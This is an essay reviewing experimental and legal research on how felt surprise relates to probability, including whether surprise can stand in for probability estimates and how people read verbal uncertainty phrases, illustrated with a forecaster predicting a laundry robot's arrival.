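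In 2003 the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren published experiments in which less probable outcomes were not always more surprising. Maguire and colleagues describe the best known one. People read about Erik, a runner with two laps left in a 5,000-metre race. One group read that all the runners were bunched together. The other read that Erik was second, far ahead of everyone except the leader. The second group gave him a better chance of winning, 37.4% against 14.1%, but also said his win would surprise them slightly more, 4.16 against 3.96 on a five-point scale. The difference in surprise is small, but if surprise depended only on probability, the second group should have been clearly less surprised.

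Teigen and Keren concluded that surprise depends on how much an outcome contrasts with what the person expected instead. Erik's win contrasts with expectations when another runner has a clear lead, but no result contrasts much when the runners are bunched together, because nobody is the favourite.

They also tested other kinds of contrast, and in one experiment an unexpected event was more surprising the more it differed from what had come before. Reisenzein and colleagues think probability may still explain this, because an unusual event can violate several expectations at once. Someone expecting a red square is wrong about the colour if a green square appears, but wrong about both colour and shape if a yellow circle does. By either explanation, a robot with arms would surprise the forecaster more than a washing machine that also folds, even if she thought them equally likely. Going by her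 surprise, she would then underestimate the chance of the robot.

Luís Macedo, Rainer Reisenzein and Amílcar Cardoso turned the contrast hypothesis into a formula in which surprise at an outcome A is log₂(1 + P(M) − P(A)), where M is the most likely outcome. Reisenzein and colleagues report that the formula fits surprise ratings reasonably well in several kinds of situation with more than two outcomes. The table shows how much the choice of formula matters even with only two outcomes.

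| Surprise at an outcome, from 0 to 1 | Probability if surprise is 1 − *p* | Probability under the contrast formula, with two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 13% |

With more than two outcomes, the same probability can produce very different amounts of surprise. Suppose the forecaster gives the robot a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, a 45% chance of arriving from 2033 to 2040, and a 35% chance of arriving later or never. Her surprise at arrival by 2032 is 0.32. A colleague who also says 20%, but treats everything else as a single outcome with an 80% chance, has a surprise of 0.68. If the forecaster converts her 0.32 as though she had considered only two outcomes, she gets about 38%, nearly double her actual probability. A probability inferred from surprise therefore tends to be too high when a person has no clear favourite among the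 alternatives, and too low when she has a strong one.

Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, found a similar pattern with real outcomes. They asked people to guess the weights of strangers in photographs and the numbers on bingo balls. For each guess, participants gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell outside the range about equally often, 31% of the time for weights and 34% for bingo balls. But participants found the misses on weights much more surprising, rating them 5.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.31 for bingo balls. Every bingo number is equally likely, so there is no favourite for the result to contrast with. However, participants also felt less confident about the bingo balls, which could explain part of the difference.

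Maguire and colleagues tested the contrast hypothesis on 100 students, using 16 everyday situations with imagined endings. Some students rated surprise and others rated probability. Surprise had a correlation of −0.52 with the ending's own probability, and adding the contrast with the expected ending didn't improve the prediction. Contrast alone had a correlation of 0.30 with surprise, which is in the direction Teigen and Keren would predict but was not statistically significant. With only 32 endings to compare, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

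### A story that explains the outcome

Maguire and colleagues argue instead that people are surprised when they can't easily fit an event into their understanding of a situation. They asked 84 students how likely it was to rain the next day and how surprising rain would be. When students read "It rains one day a week", they put the chance at 15% on average and their surprise at 2.6 out of 7. When they read a forecast of high pressure and clear skies, they gave rain about the same chance, 16%, but their surprise rose to 5.2. Rain is easy to reconcile with a statement that it rains once a week, but it conflicts with a specific forecast of clear skies.

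Maguire and colleagues left out 23 students who had put the chance of rain above 20% after reading that it rains one day a week. This probably brought the two average probabilities closer together. Even so, the remaining students knew that rain was unlikely and didn't expect to be surprised by it.

A forecaster's surprise can likewise depend on what she has in mind. If she starts from a general rule, such as "about one in six promised household machines arrives on time", an early robot will hardly surprise her because it fits the rule. It will surprise her a lot if she starts from a news report that the leading company has just cancelled its project. Even if she puts the chance at about one in six in both cases, her reaction will suggest a higher probability in the first.

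Maguire and colleagues then directly tested the effect of explanations by asking 52 students to rate how surprising the endings of different scenarios were. In one scenario, Anna has a job interview and sets her alarm for 7 a.m., but the alarm doesn't ring. On average, students rated unexpected endings like this at 4.95 out of 7. When the ending included a cause, such as a power cut during the night, the rating fell to 4.46. An irrelevant detail, such as Anna having a quiet night, made no difference. The added cause reduced surprise even though a power cut and a silent alarm together can't be more probable than a silent alarm for any reason.

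Who supplied the explanation also mattered. In a third experiment, with 95 students, surprise at unexpected endings averaged 5.01 in the control group. Students who first wrote down their own explanation were about as surprised, at 4.84. But when Maguire and colleagues added the most common of these explanations to the ending, another group's surprise averaged 3.97. Perhaps the students who wrote explanations still knew they were guessing, while those who read one took it as part of what had happened.

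A forecaster who relies on her surprise is most at risk of overestimating a probability when she reads somebody else's detailed scenario. Suppose she is estimating the probability that a laundry robot will go on sale by the end of 2032. She reads a scenario in which a large manufacturer buys a company that makes robot hands in 2028, parts become cheaper in 2029, and the robot goes on sale in 2031. Each step may make the ending feel less surprising, though the whole scenario is less probable than a robot going on sale by the end of 2032 in any way at all. The scenario can justify a higher probability if she learns something new from it about what is feasible. If it only makes the robot easier to picture, a probability based on her surprise will be too high.

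Asking for a percentage would not necessarily protect her. In the experiment with 100 students, adding an explanation reduced surprise from 5.07 to 4.21 and raised the average probability rating from 15.2% to 24.2%. The students rated the ending with an explanation as more probable in 15 of the 16 situations, although it could not have been more probable in any of them. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Maguire and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes judge how likely an event is by how much it would surprise them.

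In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, Foster and Keane propose that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. For example, Margaret Thatcher's death surprised people less than Michael Jackson's because everyone knew she was old and unwell. In eight experiments, they found that difficulty of explanation was the best predictor of surprise, and that people were more surprised when they had to find several explanations for an outcome than when they had to find one. A forecaster who has to list several ways the robot could arrive by 2032 might therefore find its arrival more surprising and lower her estimate, even though several possible routes are normally a reason to raise it.

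Reisenzein and colleagues call the evidence for this account inconclusive. They defend a theory that they helped to develop, in which surprise comes from the mismatch between an event and what a person believed, but they have several good objections:

- Slot-machine results surprise people more when they are less likely, although the explanation is always chance.
- Children found it much harder than adults to explain a surprising change in one experiment, but they didn't report more surprise.
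- An explanation may work by changing how likely the outcome seems, as the students' percentages suggest it did.

They also dispute Foster and Keane's evidence that surprise and probability are not always correlated. Foster and Keane found a correlation of −0.83 between the two for one group of scenarios, but no significant correlation for three others. The first group had only six scenarios, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.81 to count as significant. When Reisenzein repeated the experiment with 72 people and compared individuals instead of scenarios, he again found strong correlations between surprise and unexpectedness.

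In *Shades of surprise*, Gerten and Topolinski (2019) tested both accounts in experiments with a total of 1,257 people, who were told to expect ten items of a certain type on a screen. The experiments varied how far the surprising event departed from this expectation and how easily people could make sense of it. Gerten's *Understanding Unpredictability* concludes that the main cause of surprise was how unexpected the event was, not how easily people could make sense of it.

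But much of the evidence against the explanation account comes from real events, such as slot-machine results and changes on a screen, while Maguire and colleagues used imagined endings throughout. People may judge an imagined ending partly by how easily they can construct it, and an explanation makes that easier. So even if Reisenzein and colleagues are right about surprise in general, a forecaster picturing the robot should still worry that a persuasive story may reduce their surprise.

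### Surprise among the overconfident

In the first of their three studies, Moore and Schatz asked 446 people to guess the weights of five strangers from photographs. Participants said how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds, saw the answer, and rated their surprise from 0 to 100. Their guesses were within ten pounds 36% of the time, but their average confidence was 66%.

People were more surprised when they guessed wrong, with an average surprise of 60.6, compared with 28.6 when they guessed correctly. For each extra ten points of confidence, they were about six points more surprised by a wrong guess and about six points less surprised by a correct one.

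These averages are close to the 1 − *p* formula. Participants had been 65.7% confident before their wrong guesses, so the formula predicts a surprise of 65.7. They had been 66.3% confident before their correct guesses, so it predicts 33.7. Both predictions are about five points too high. Individual ratings varied much more, and the correlation between confidence and surprise at being wrong was only 0.45.

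On average, surprise reflected what people believed, including their mistakes. Anyone who used the formula to estimate the chance of a wrong guess from their surprise would have got about 39%, but 64% of guesses were wrong. Similarly, a forecaster who is too sure that the robot won't arrive by 2032 will be too surprised when she pictures it, and the probability she estimates from that surprise will be too low.

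Whether surprise corrects overconfidence is unclear. In the second study, participants who had just been surprised were no less confident about their next guess. In the third, they were less confident, although they still overestimated their accuracy overall. Participants saw each answer moments after guessing, while the laundry forecaster has to wait years for one.

Moore and Schatz also found that the result depends on how people express confidence. When they measured it by the width of the 50% ranges in the second study, confidence hardly predicted surprise. People who gave wider ranges even tended to say they felt slightly more confident, although a wider range should mean less confidence. So if a forecaster says the robot has a 50% chance of arriving between 2035 and 2050, that range may be a poor guide to how surprised she would be if it arrived in 2032.

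### Hopes, fears and hindsight

Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which half the participants received a coffee mug at random. Everyone rated how surprising their own outcome was and how surprising the other outcome would have been. Getting a mug scored 5.1 out of 7 and not getting one scored 3.0, even though the odds were equal. If we rescale these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and apply the 1 − *p* formula, they correspond to probabilities of about 32% for getting a mug and 67% for not getting one.

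Mellers and colleagues suggest that people were surprised to get a mug because experimenters don't usually give them out. Reisenzein and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the effects of good and bad outcomes in general. In lotteries, wins often surprise people more than losses at the same odds. In exams and other tests of skill, failures usually surprise them more than successes, especially when the result matters. In experiments with unexpected pictures, pleasant and unpleasant ones were equally surprising. Reisenzein and colleagues argue that pleasantness has no effect of its own. In their view, people bring expectations from everyday life, where lottery wins are rare and they usually succeed at what they attempt, and these expectations persist even when the experimenter states different odds.

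The effect on a technology forecast would depend on the forecaster's relation to the technology. To someone who hates doing laundry, the robot is like a lottery prize, so its arrival may surprise her too much and lead her to underestimate its chances. To an engineer building it, a missed deadline is a failure at something partly under her control, so it may surprise her too much and lead her to overestimate the chance of arrival. Nobody in these experiments was forecasting technology, but if the results carry over, the people who know most about a project would be especially likely to misread their own surprise.

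People tend to remember an event as more predictable than it seemed beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Mellers and colleagues point out that this makes past events less surprising in retrospect. Foster and Keane cite research suggesting that a surprising event produces this bias only when people find a good explanation for it. Successful technologies usually have one, because journalists and historians have written about how they succeeded. If the forecaster compares how surprised she imagines being at the robot with how surprised she remembers being at the smartphone, the smartphone will seem more predictable even if both looked equally unlikely in advance, and she will set the robot's probability too low.

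People also differ in how easily they are surprised. Mellers and colleagues report that East Asians were less surprised than Westerners when a person's behaviour contradicted expectations, as when a generous student at a religious college acted selfishly. In another experiment, Western students reported more surprise than East Asian students at an unannounced gift. Reisenzein and colleagues cite several studies in which the same unexpected event surprised people more when they were doing a more demanding task. A single conversion from surprise to probability would therefore give different answers for two people with the same credence, and perhaps for the same person when doing an easy task and a demanding one.

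### Imagined surprise compared with real surprise

The third study by Moore and Schatz compared the two reactions in the same people. The 151 participants guessed strangers' weights and the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Before each result, half of them predicted how surprised they would be if their guess was right and if it was wrong, and afterwards they rated their actual surprise. A guess counted as right if it was within ten pounds or one head of the answer.

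| | Predicted surprise, out of 7 | Actual surprise, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess was right | 3.78 | 3.30 |
| Guess was wrong | 3.61 | 4.77 |

Before learning the result, participants expected to be about equally surprised whether they were right or wrong. Once they knew it, being wrong surprised them much more than being right. If the forecaster has learned what "mildly surprised" means from real events, she may be less surprised when she imagines a robot that proves her wrong than she would be if she saw one, and so set its probability too high.

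Predicted surprise matched how often people were wrong better than actual surprise did. With the same rescaling as for the mugs, predicted surprise implies about a 56% chance of being wrong, and actual surprise about 37%. Across the whole study, people were wrong about half the time. The actual ratings may partly reflect annoyance at having guessed badly.

Predicting surprise also increased it. Participants who made predictions reported an average surprise of 4.04 after learning the results, compared with 3.39 for those who didn't. So if a forecaster writes down how surprised she expects to be by the robot, to compare with her reaction when it arrives, she may be more surprised than if she had written nothing.

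## Experiments that asked for surprise in place of a probability

A forecaster may hope that consulting her surprise will make her probability estimates more accurate, but for that, the same strength of surprise must at least correspond to the same probability each time. A few experimenters have tested this by presenting the same facts to two groups and asking one about surprise and the other about probability.

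### Asking about one outcome or both

In 2013, CFAR asked 101 people to predict facts about Americans' backgrounds, values and lifestyles, and took the true answers from surveys by the polling organisation Pew. One question concerned Americans aged 18 to 29 who call themselves conservative, and whether such a person has a tattoo. CFAR assigned people at random to three groups:

- The control group simply estimated the probability of a tattoo.
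- The one-way group imagined meeting such a person, said how surprised they would be to learn that he or she had a tattoo, and then estimated the probability.
- The two-way group said how surprised they would be by a tattoo and how surprised they would be by the lack of one, and then estimated the probability.

Everyone ended by giving a percentage, so CFAR was testing surprise as a step toward an estimate. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, and the one-way group did slightly worse than the others. CFAR thought the technique might still help people who had more instruction or who answered questions more like those they face in planning.

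But the one-way group gave significantly higher probabilities than the other two, and its average was higher on all 13 questions. That consistency is less decisive than it seems, because a few people who tend to give high probabilities could, by chance, have been in that group and raised its average on every question.

CFAR's explanation is that imagining an outcome makes it seem more probable. The two-way group imagined both the tattoo and its absence, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

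If the same thing happens with technology, a forecaster who pictures only the laundry robot in the shop will overestimate its probability, while a colleague who pictures only New Year's Eve 2032 with no robot will underestimate it. Both could start from the same evidence and the same 20%, then move in opposite directions from it. This bias may be useful in CFAR's planning exercise, because people picture failure and most of them start out too optimistic. The laundry forecaster has no similar reason to think that a push in either direction will make her estimate more accurate.

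### Risinger's ladder of words

The legal scholar Michael Risinger wanted surprise to replace probability altogether. In *Leveraging Surprise* (2018), he asks how judges should explain standards of proof, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt", to jurors. His central claim is that people believe something to the extent that they would be surprised to find out it was false. A juror inclined to convict should therefore ask herself how surprised she would be to learn that the defendant was innocent, and answer on a scale of words: mildly surprised, surprised, quite surprised, greatly surprised, astonished, shocked. For a criminal conviction, the judge might require "shocked".

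Risinger deliberately avoids numbers. The usual way to get a probability from someone is to ask what they would bet, and he thinks the resulting figures are more precise than the beliefs behind them. Different people also name very different figures, and even the average of many bets may have little to do with the facts. Many jurors have never placed a serious bet. He accepts betting as a guide when the person betting bears the consequences of a mistake, but in a trial the defendant bears them. His ladder only ranks beliefs, so its steps need not be equal and can't be added together.

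Risinger's diagram of degrees of belief puts "probably" below the level where surprise begins. Someone who thinks a statement is probably true would bet on it but wouldn't be surprised to lose. They would be surprised to be wrong only if they thought it "very probably" true. This counts against reading the laundry forecaster's "mildly surprised" as 35%, though Risinger attaches no number to "probably", and other people may use the words differently.

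Risinger expects jurors to vary, "very likely" by a lot, in how much surprise they mean by each word, so he wants to teach them a common usage through short stories. His model is a G. K. Chesterton story in which a detective is certain that the statesman Gladstone, on first meeting Queen Victoria, did not slap her on the back and offer her a cigar. The example conveys near-certainty without a percentage. Risinger admits that modern jurors know too little about Gladstone for it to work on them, and that he has no set of stories to replace it. Forecasters would need a similar story for "mildly surprised", which is harder to illustrate than near-certainty.

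Risinger also limits his method to plain facts, such as whether the defendant fired the shot. It makes little sense to ask a juror how surprised she would be to learn that her estimate of some goods' market value was wrong, because there is no single right answer. The question is meaningless for negligence, since the jury itself decides what counts as careful enough. Milestones that are hard to test have the same problem. A forecaster can picture finding the robot in a shop, but she would find it harder to picture a discovery that proved her wrong about whether AI had reached human level.

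Risinger's colleagues replied in the same issue of the law review. Allen (2018), in *The Declining Utility of Analyzing Burdens of Persuasion*, suspects that asking people whether they would be really surprised is much like asking whether they would make a really big bet. Risinger answers that a bet makes jurors think about their own gains and losses, and that a gruesome crime might then change how much proof they demand. He thinks asking about surprise is a direct way to ask about certainty. His answer is weaker if Baras and Na'aman are right that surprise depends on how much an event matters to us.

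Allen also objects that a verdict can be wrong in many ways. A witness may have lied, the police may have planted evidence, or something new may turn up. Some of these discoveries would greatly surprise the juror and others wouldn't. Risinger replies that the juror needn't imagine how the mistake came to light, only that it somehow did. A forecaster has the same difficulty with the robot. It might come from a famous manufacturer, an unknown start-up or a company that makes warehouse machines. If she pictures one of these in detail, as Nanda recommends, she may be reacting to that route rather than to the robot's arrival in general. Risinger would advise her to leave the scene vague, but then she would have less to react to.

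Allen also imagines a juror who would be very surprised if the defendant were innocent, until she finds that a reasonable fellow juror thinks he is. After that, she wouldn't be very surprised to be wrong. Risinger says she should then vote to acquit. That seems right, because the other juror's opinion is a reason to be less sure.

Pardo (2018), in *Epistemology, Psychology, and Standards of Proof*, distinguishes how surprised jurors would be from how surprised they should be. Teaching them to use "shocked" the same way would make their reports comparable, but it wouldn't make their beliefs more accurate. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a scientist has built a bomb. In one, the bomb explodes if a particular set of numbers comes up in the next lottery draw. In the other, it explodes only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by ten furlongs,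 a minor football team beats Manchester United by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next speech. The odds against an explosion are fourteen million to one in both examples.

Pardo thinks the second explosion would and should be more surprising, because much more would have to happen differently for it to occur. If so, no chart could convert surprise into percentages, even for a juror who was always exactly as surprised as they should be. Two forecasters could give the robot the same small chance, but one who thought it depended on a single executive's decision would be less surprised by it than one who thought it needed a string of odd events.

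Nance (2018), in *Formalism and Potential Surprise*, asks why a task that is supposed to be rational should rest on an emotion. Risinger thinks this question reflects a misunderstanding of emotions, since people need some of them to reason well.

### Seven murder cases

In *Surprise vs. Probability as a Metric for Proof*, Ginther and Cheng (2018) tested how people use surprise to judge evidence. They recruited 593 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks and analysed the answers of 469, excluding those who took an abnormal amount of time.

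Each person read one of seven versions of a story in which Bob faces trial for murdering his friend and co-worker James. The evidence ranges from almost certain innocence to almost certain guilt:

- In the weakest case, the blood on the knife comes from James and another man, who isn't Bob.
- In the fourth, the only evidence is a witness who reports a loud argument between the two men at a bar around the time of the death.
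- In the fifth, James disappears after a camping trip with Bob, who becomes the sole owner of a building they had shared.
- In the sixth, the two men argue over an affair between James and Bob's wife, and another witness hears gunshots soon afterwards.
- In the strongest, a camera films Bob shooting James, and a police officer catches him with the gun.

Ginther and Cheng then asked each person one of four questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked everyone whether Bob was guilty. The table shows how closely the answers to each question matched people's own verdicts. An r² of 1 means a perfect correlation, and 0 means no correlation.

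| Question | r² with the person's own verdict | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Bob murdered James | 0.63 | Ordinary |
| Surprise at learning that he did not | 0.52 | Ordinary |
| Surprise at learning that he did | 0.32 | Wider |
| Probability that he did not | 0.25 | Ordinary |

Surprise at Bob's innocence worked well. Across the seven cases, the typical answer was close to the typical probability of guilt, and it followed the share of people who would convict at least as closely as the probability did. People also disagreed about as much over surprise as over probability. Ginther and Cheng had already found much the same in a pilot study with different stories.

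Surprise at Bob's guilt should have matched the probability of innocence in the same way, but it didn't. In the fourth, fifth and sixth cases, people typically put the probability of innocence at about 50%, yet their surprise at guilt was only about 20 out of 100. The gap narrowed as the evidence grew stronger, but remained large until the case with the video.

Given these answers, no single rule can convert surprise at one outcome into the probability that people state for the other. The rule would have to turn a surprise of 20 into a probability of about 20% in the innocence direction, but about 50% for the middling cases in the guilt direction. If the laundry forecaster had worked out her scale by imagining technologies that failed to arrive, she couldn't assume that it also applied when she imagined one arriving.

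It also seems unlikely that people worked out a probability and reported it as surprise. If they had, both pairs of answers should have matched.

The probability answers may be at fault, however. Opposite answers about the same evidence should add up to 100, so as the case against Bob grows stronger, one line on a graph should rise while the other falls, forming an X. Ginther and Cheng found an X for the two surprise questions but not for the two probability questions, because the probability of innocence stayed nearly flat across cases of middling strength. This is a loose test, since two lines can cross without adding up to 100, and different people answered the opposite questions. But it suggests that "What is the probability that Bob did not murder James?" was the question people handled badly. Perhaps some said 50% to mean that they couldn't tell. Ginther and Cheng had no explanation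 and suggested interviewing people about their reasoning.

The low surprise at guilt may also help to explain CFAR's result. Suppose someone says that Bob's guilt would surprise her by only 20 out of 100, and then has to estimate its probability. She may choose a high number, perhaps 80%, to be consistent with her first answer. CFAR's one-way group could have done the same with tattoos, even if imagining had no effect of its own. Asking about both outcomes would help here too, because someone who found that neither would surprise her much would have less reason to choose a high number.

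A forecaster who pictures the robot's arrival may be in the less favourable position. Surprise at guilt varied most from person to person, and arrival is the event in question here, as guilt is in a trial. That arrival resembles guilt in this respect is a guess, because the stories were all about a past crime.

Ginther and Cheng describe the verdict as the second question in one place and as the first in another, so the order is unclear. If the verdict came first, people may have picked a number to fit the verdict they had just given, which would make the r² values too high. With seven stories and four questions, only about 17 people answered each combination, so the typical answers for a single case are rough estimates.

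We can learn little about Risinger's words from the experiment. Ginther and Cheng used a numerical scale so that they could compare surprise with probability, although Risinger had wanted to avoid that. They thought that any conversion of his words into numbers would be subjective and open to dispute. If two people both answered 30, one might call that "mildly surprised" and the other "quite surprised", and the scale would not record the difference.

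### Surprise and base rates

Asking for surprise would have an advantage if it protected people from a common mistake about probability. Ginther and Cheng looked for this advantage in a smaller study of 357 people. In the study's story, someone has smashed car windows outside a baseball game where 85% of the fans wore green and 15% wore blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the culprit wore blue.

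Of every 100 fans, 15 wear blue, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them blue. The other 85 wear green, and he would wrongly call 17 of them blue. So the chance that the culprit wore blue is 12 out of 12 + 17, or 41%. Most people said 80%, because they relied on the witness and ignored the base rate, the share of fans who wore blue.

Other people said how surprised they would be if the culprit had worn green. Only 57% of them gave an answer above 50, compared with 80% of those who estimated the probability of blue. Ginther and Cheng suggest that surprise may reduce the neglect of base rates. But the halfway point of a surprise scale needn't mean a probability of 50%, and they acknowledge that the two sets of answers are hard to compare. In the murder cases, which involved no base rate, surprise at guilt was still 30 points lower than the probability of innocence. Low surprise ratings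 could therefore be mistaken for good reasoning.

Prime and Shultz (2011), in *Explicit Bayesian Reasoning with Frequencies, Probabilities, and Surprisals*, had found the opposite in a better test. They thought surprise might come more naturally than probability, because people know at once that a collapsing motorway bridge would surprise them but have no idea how to estimate its probability. They gave 333 people, recruited through the social networks of four Canadian universities, four problems like the one about the windows. Half the groups answered with a probability, and the others rated their surprise from 1 to 9. Some groups read percentages, such as "85% of the cabs", while others read counts, such as 102 green cabs and 18 blue ones.

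Across the four problems, Prime and Shultz varied both the base rate and the specific evidence, setting each at about 85% (favouring the outcome) or 15% (counting against it). The outcome's probability is 97% when both favour it, 50% when they conflict, and 3% when both count against it. Because the two are equally important, anyone who reasons correctly should respond as strongly to the base rate as to the evidence.

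In every group, the evidence accounted for more of the variation in people's answers than the base rate did. The difference was smallest among people who read percentages and answered in percentages, where the evidence accounted for 2.5 times as much. When people read percentages and rated their surprise, the ratio rose to 4.5. When they read counts and rated their surprise, the base rate had no detectable effect.

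People preferred rating surprise. Among those asked for probabilities, 61% dropped out, compared with 43% of those asked to rate surprise. Prime and Shultz call surprise ratings "the junk food of probabilistic inference". The difference in dropout rates also weakens their comparison, because the people who persisted with probabilities may have been unusually good with numbers. But Prime and Shultz measured how ratings changed with the base rate, so their result doesn't depend on what a rating of five means. On base rates, this result deserves more weight than the study of the windows.

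Suppose that 15% of promised household machines arrive on time, and that the laundry forecaster has just watched an impressive demonstration. Demonstrations this good precede 85% of the machines that arrive on time and 15% of those that don't, so the probability that this machine arrives on time is 50%. If she relies on her surprise, and it depends mostly on the demonstration, she may react as though the probability were 85%. She would do better to write down the base rate and calculate the probability.

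### Degrees of disbelief

Psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada asked people to rate surprise on a different scale, taken from Spohn's ranking theory. It runs from 0, for an outcome that wouldn't be surprising, to infinity, for one that a person considers impossible. According to *New Work on Negative Ranks and How We Handle Uncertainty* (Anderson, 2023), the motive was that people are so bad at giving correct probabilities, and fall for so many fallacies, that probability can't fully explain how they deal with uncertainty.

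Go and Anderson, in *Behavioural and theoretical support for ranking theory as an alternative model*, found that people used this scale consistently in experiments with 168, 63 and 200 participants. Their ratings had a logarithmic relationship with their probabilities. In the version of the theory behind these experiments, an outcome's rating is the logarithm of the ratio of the most likely outcome's probability to its own. For example, if three outcomes have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, their ratings are 0, 2.4 and 4 with logarithms to base 2.

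With a base of 2, a rating of 2 for the laundry robot would mean that non-arrival is 2², or four, times as likely as arrival, so the probability of arrival would be 20%. But the base need not be 2. If a person's ratings followed base 10, the same rating would mean that non-arrival is a hundred times as likely as arrival, and the probability of arrival would be about 1%. The forecaster would have to find out her own base before she could convert her ratings into probabilities.

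A rating of 0 was even less informative, because people gave probabilities from 0 to 100% for outcomes they said wouldn't surprise them. So when someone says "I would not be surprised", we may learn almost nothing about the probability they would give. The probability at which people began to report surprise also varied by topic, so a forecaster can't assume that her own mild surprise begins at the same probability for robots as for the weather.

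Some participants imagined buying a property in Toronto and rated how surprised they would be if its value had risen, fallen or stayed the same five years later. This was the closest any experiment in this section came to a technology forecast. The participants in all these experiments were students, online workers and other members of the public, not chosen for forecasting skill. None of the experimenters asked about a date decades away, and none offered "mildly surprised" as an answer and then asked what probability it meant.

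In another of the Waterloo experiments, 255 people played hide-and-seek against opponents who chose among three rooms with set probabilities, such as 80%, 15% and 5%, so the experimenters had true probabilities to compare with the players' answers. After conversion, the surprise ratings matched the true probabilities 115 times, while the percentages people stated directly matched them only 61 times. That is the best result for surprise in any of these experiments, but the players had watched each opponent hide many times, and the laundry forecaster has no similar series of robots to learn from. Even with that experience, players disagreed widely about rooms that an opponent never used. Some said that finding the opponent there was impossible, and others said that it would hardly surprise them.

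Go (2024), in *Empirical Adequacy of Ranking Theory*, also compared surprise with choices between bets, using a puzzle named after Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. If their bets revealed their probabilities, they would have to think red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the second urn, which is impossible. Go found that this dislike of the unknown urn was weaker when people rated their disbelief, and concluded that the ratings reflected their beliefs better than their choices did.

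This gives some support to Risinger's complaint about bets. A forecaster who knows little about robotics might refuse to pay $20 for a ticket on the laundry robot only because she dislikes betting on something she doesn't understand, and her surprise might then be a better guide to her beliefs. But if she wouldn't be surprised whether or not the robot arrived, both ratings are 0, and the formula converts them to 50%, as it would for a coin she had tossed a thousand times.

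## Surveys of what uncertainty phrases mean in numbers

When a forecaster writes "I would be mildly surprised" without giving a percentage, readers have to supply one. Researchers have studied how people turn dozens of other phrases, such as "unlikely" and "a serious possibility", into numbers. Many of the surveys come from intelligence work, where officials must decide how seriously to take a warning without a number.

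### From Yugoslavia to an online quiz

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board responsible for the report the same question. Their figures ran from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

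Kent and a colleague tried to fix the vocabulary. They first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take 10
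- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take 5

They wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to write "serious possibility" again.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a number on 41 expressions, choosing from 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of people were within ten points of the most common answer. Only 16 expressions met that standard. "Unlikely" was one of them. Its most common answer was 20%, and 80% of analysts were within ten points of that. For "serious possibility", the analysts' most common answer was 60%, but only 49% of them were within ten points of it.

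*CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) describes the largest open collection of such judgements, an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. They also compared pairs of phrases and said which conveyed the higher probability. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of the answers. The median for "unlikely" was 20%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 5% to 30%. For "could happen", the median was 40% and the same range was 15% to 60%. People disagreed most about "realistic possibility", for which the range was 25% to 80%. The participants were volunteers, mostly native English speakers, so a more varied group might disagree even more.

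A single percentage may not show how vague a reader finds a phrase, so the Good Judgment team, which ran a large forecasting project, asked for three (Mellers, 2014). People imagined reading a sentence in an intelligence report, such as one calling it "doubtful" that North Korea would launch another multistage rocket or missile before September 2014. They gave the lowest plausible, highest plausible and best readings of the sentence as probabilities. The questionnaire combined five phrases ("almost impossible", "doubtful", "possible", "likely" and "almost certain") with five events. Afterwards, people gave their own probability for each event, so the team could check whether they had reported what the phrase meant or what they believed themselves.

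Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) studied what makes a good forecaster. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, they call people consistent if they judge comparable things alike, and discriminating if they judge different things differently. A consistent reader would give "likely" about the same number for a missile launch as for China's growth rate, and a discriminating one would separate "doubtful" from "almost impossible". Superforecasters, their project's most accurate forecasters, matched or beat other forecasters and undergraduates on tests of both qualities. But a consistent reader who takes "doubtful" to mean 15% will still misunderstand a consistent writer who uses it for 35%.

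### Why one phrase gets different numbers

People use the words differently. Kucharski found in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that Americans gave only very slightly higher estimates than Britons, so nationality explains little of the difference. Occupation may matter more, since policy officers in Wark's survey tended to give lower numbers than analysts. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 80% among the officers and 90% among the analysts.

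The base rate of an event also affects how people interpret a phrase. "It may snow tomorrow" suggests a higher probability in January than in May, because listeners combine the phrase with what they know about the weather. *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, cites research on weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular numbers with particular phrases, but whose interpretations still vary as much as other people's when the context changes.

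Wintle and colleagues add that people interpret a phrase differently depending on how severe the consequences are, so the same phrase can suggest different numbers for an infection and for a death. One explanation is politeness, since a patient told that a serious complication is "possible" may suspect the doctor of softening bad news and assume a higher probability than the doctor meant. Readers may make the same adjustment when a forecaster says she would be "mildly surprised" by a dangerous technology, but are less likely to for a laundry robot.

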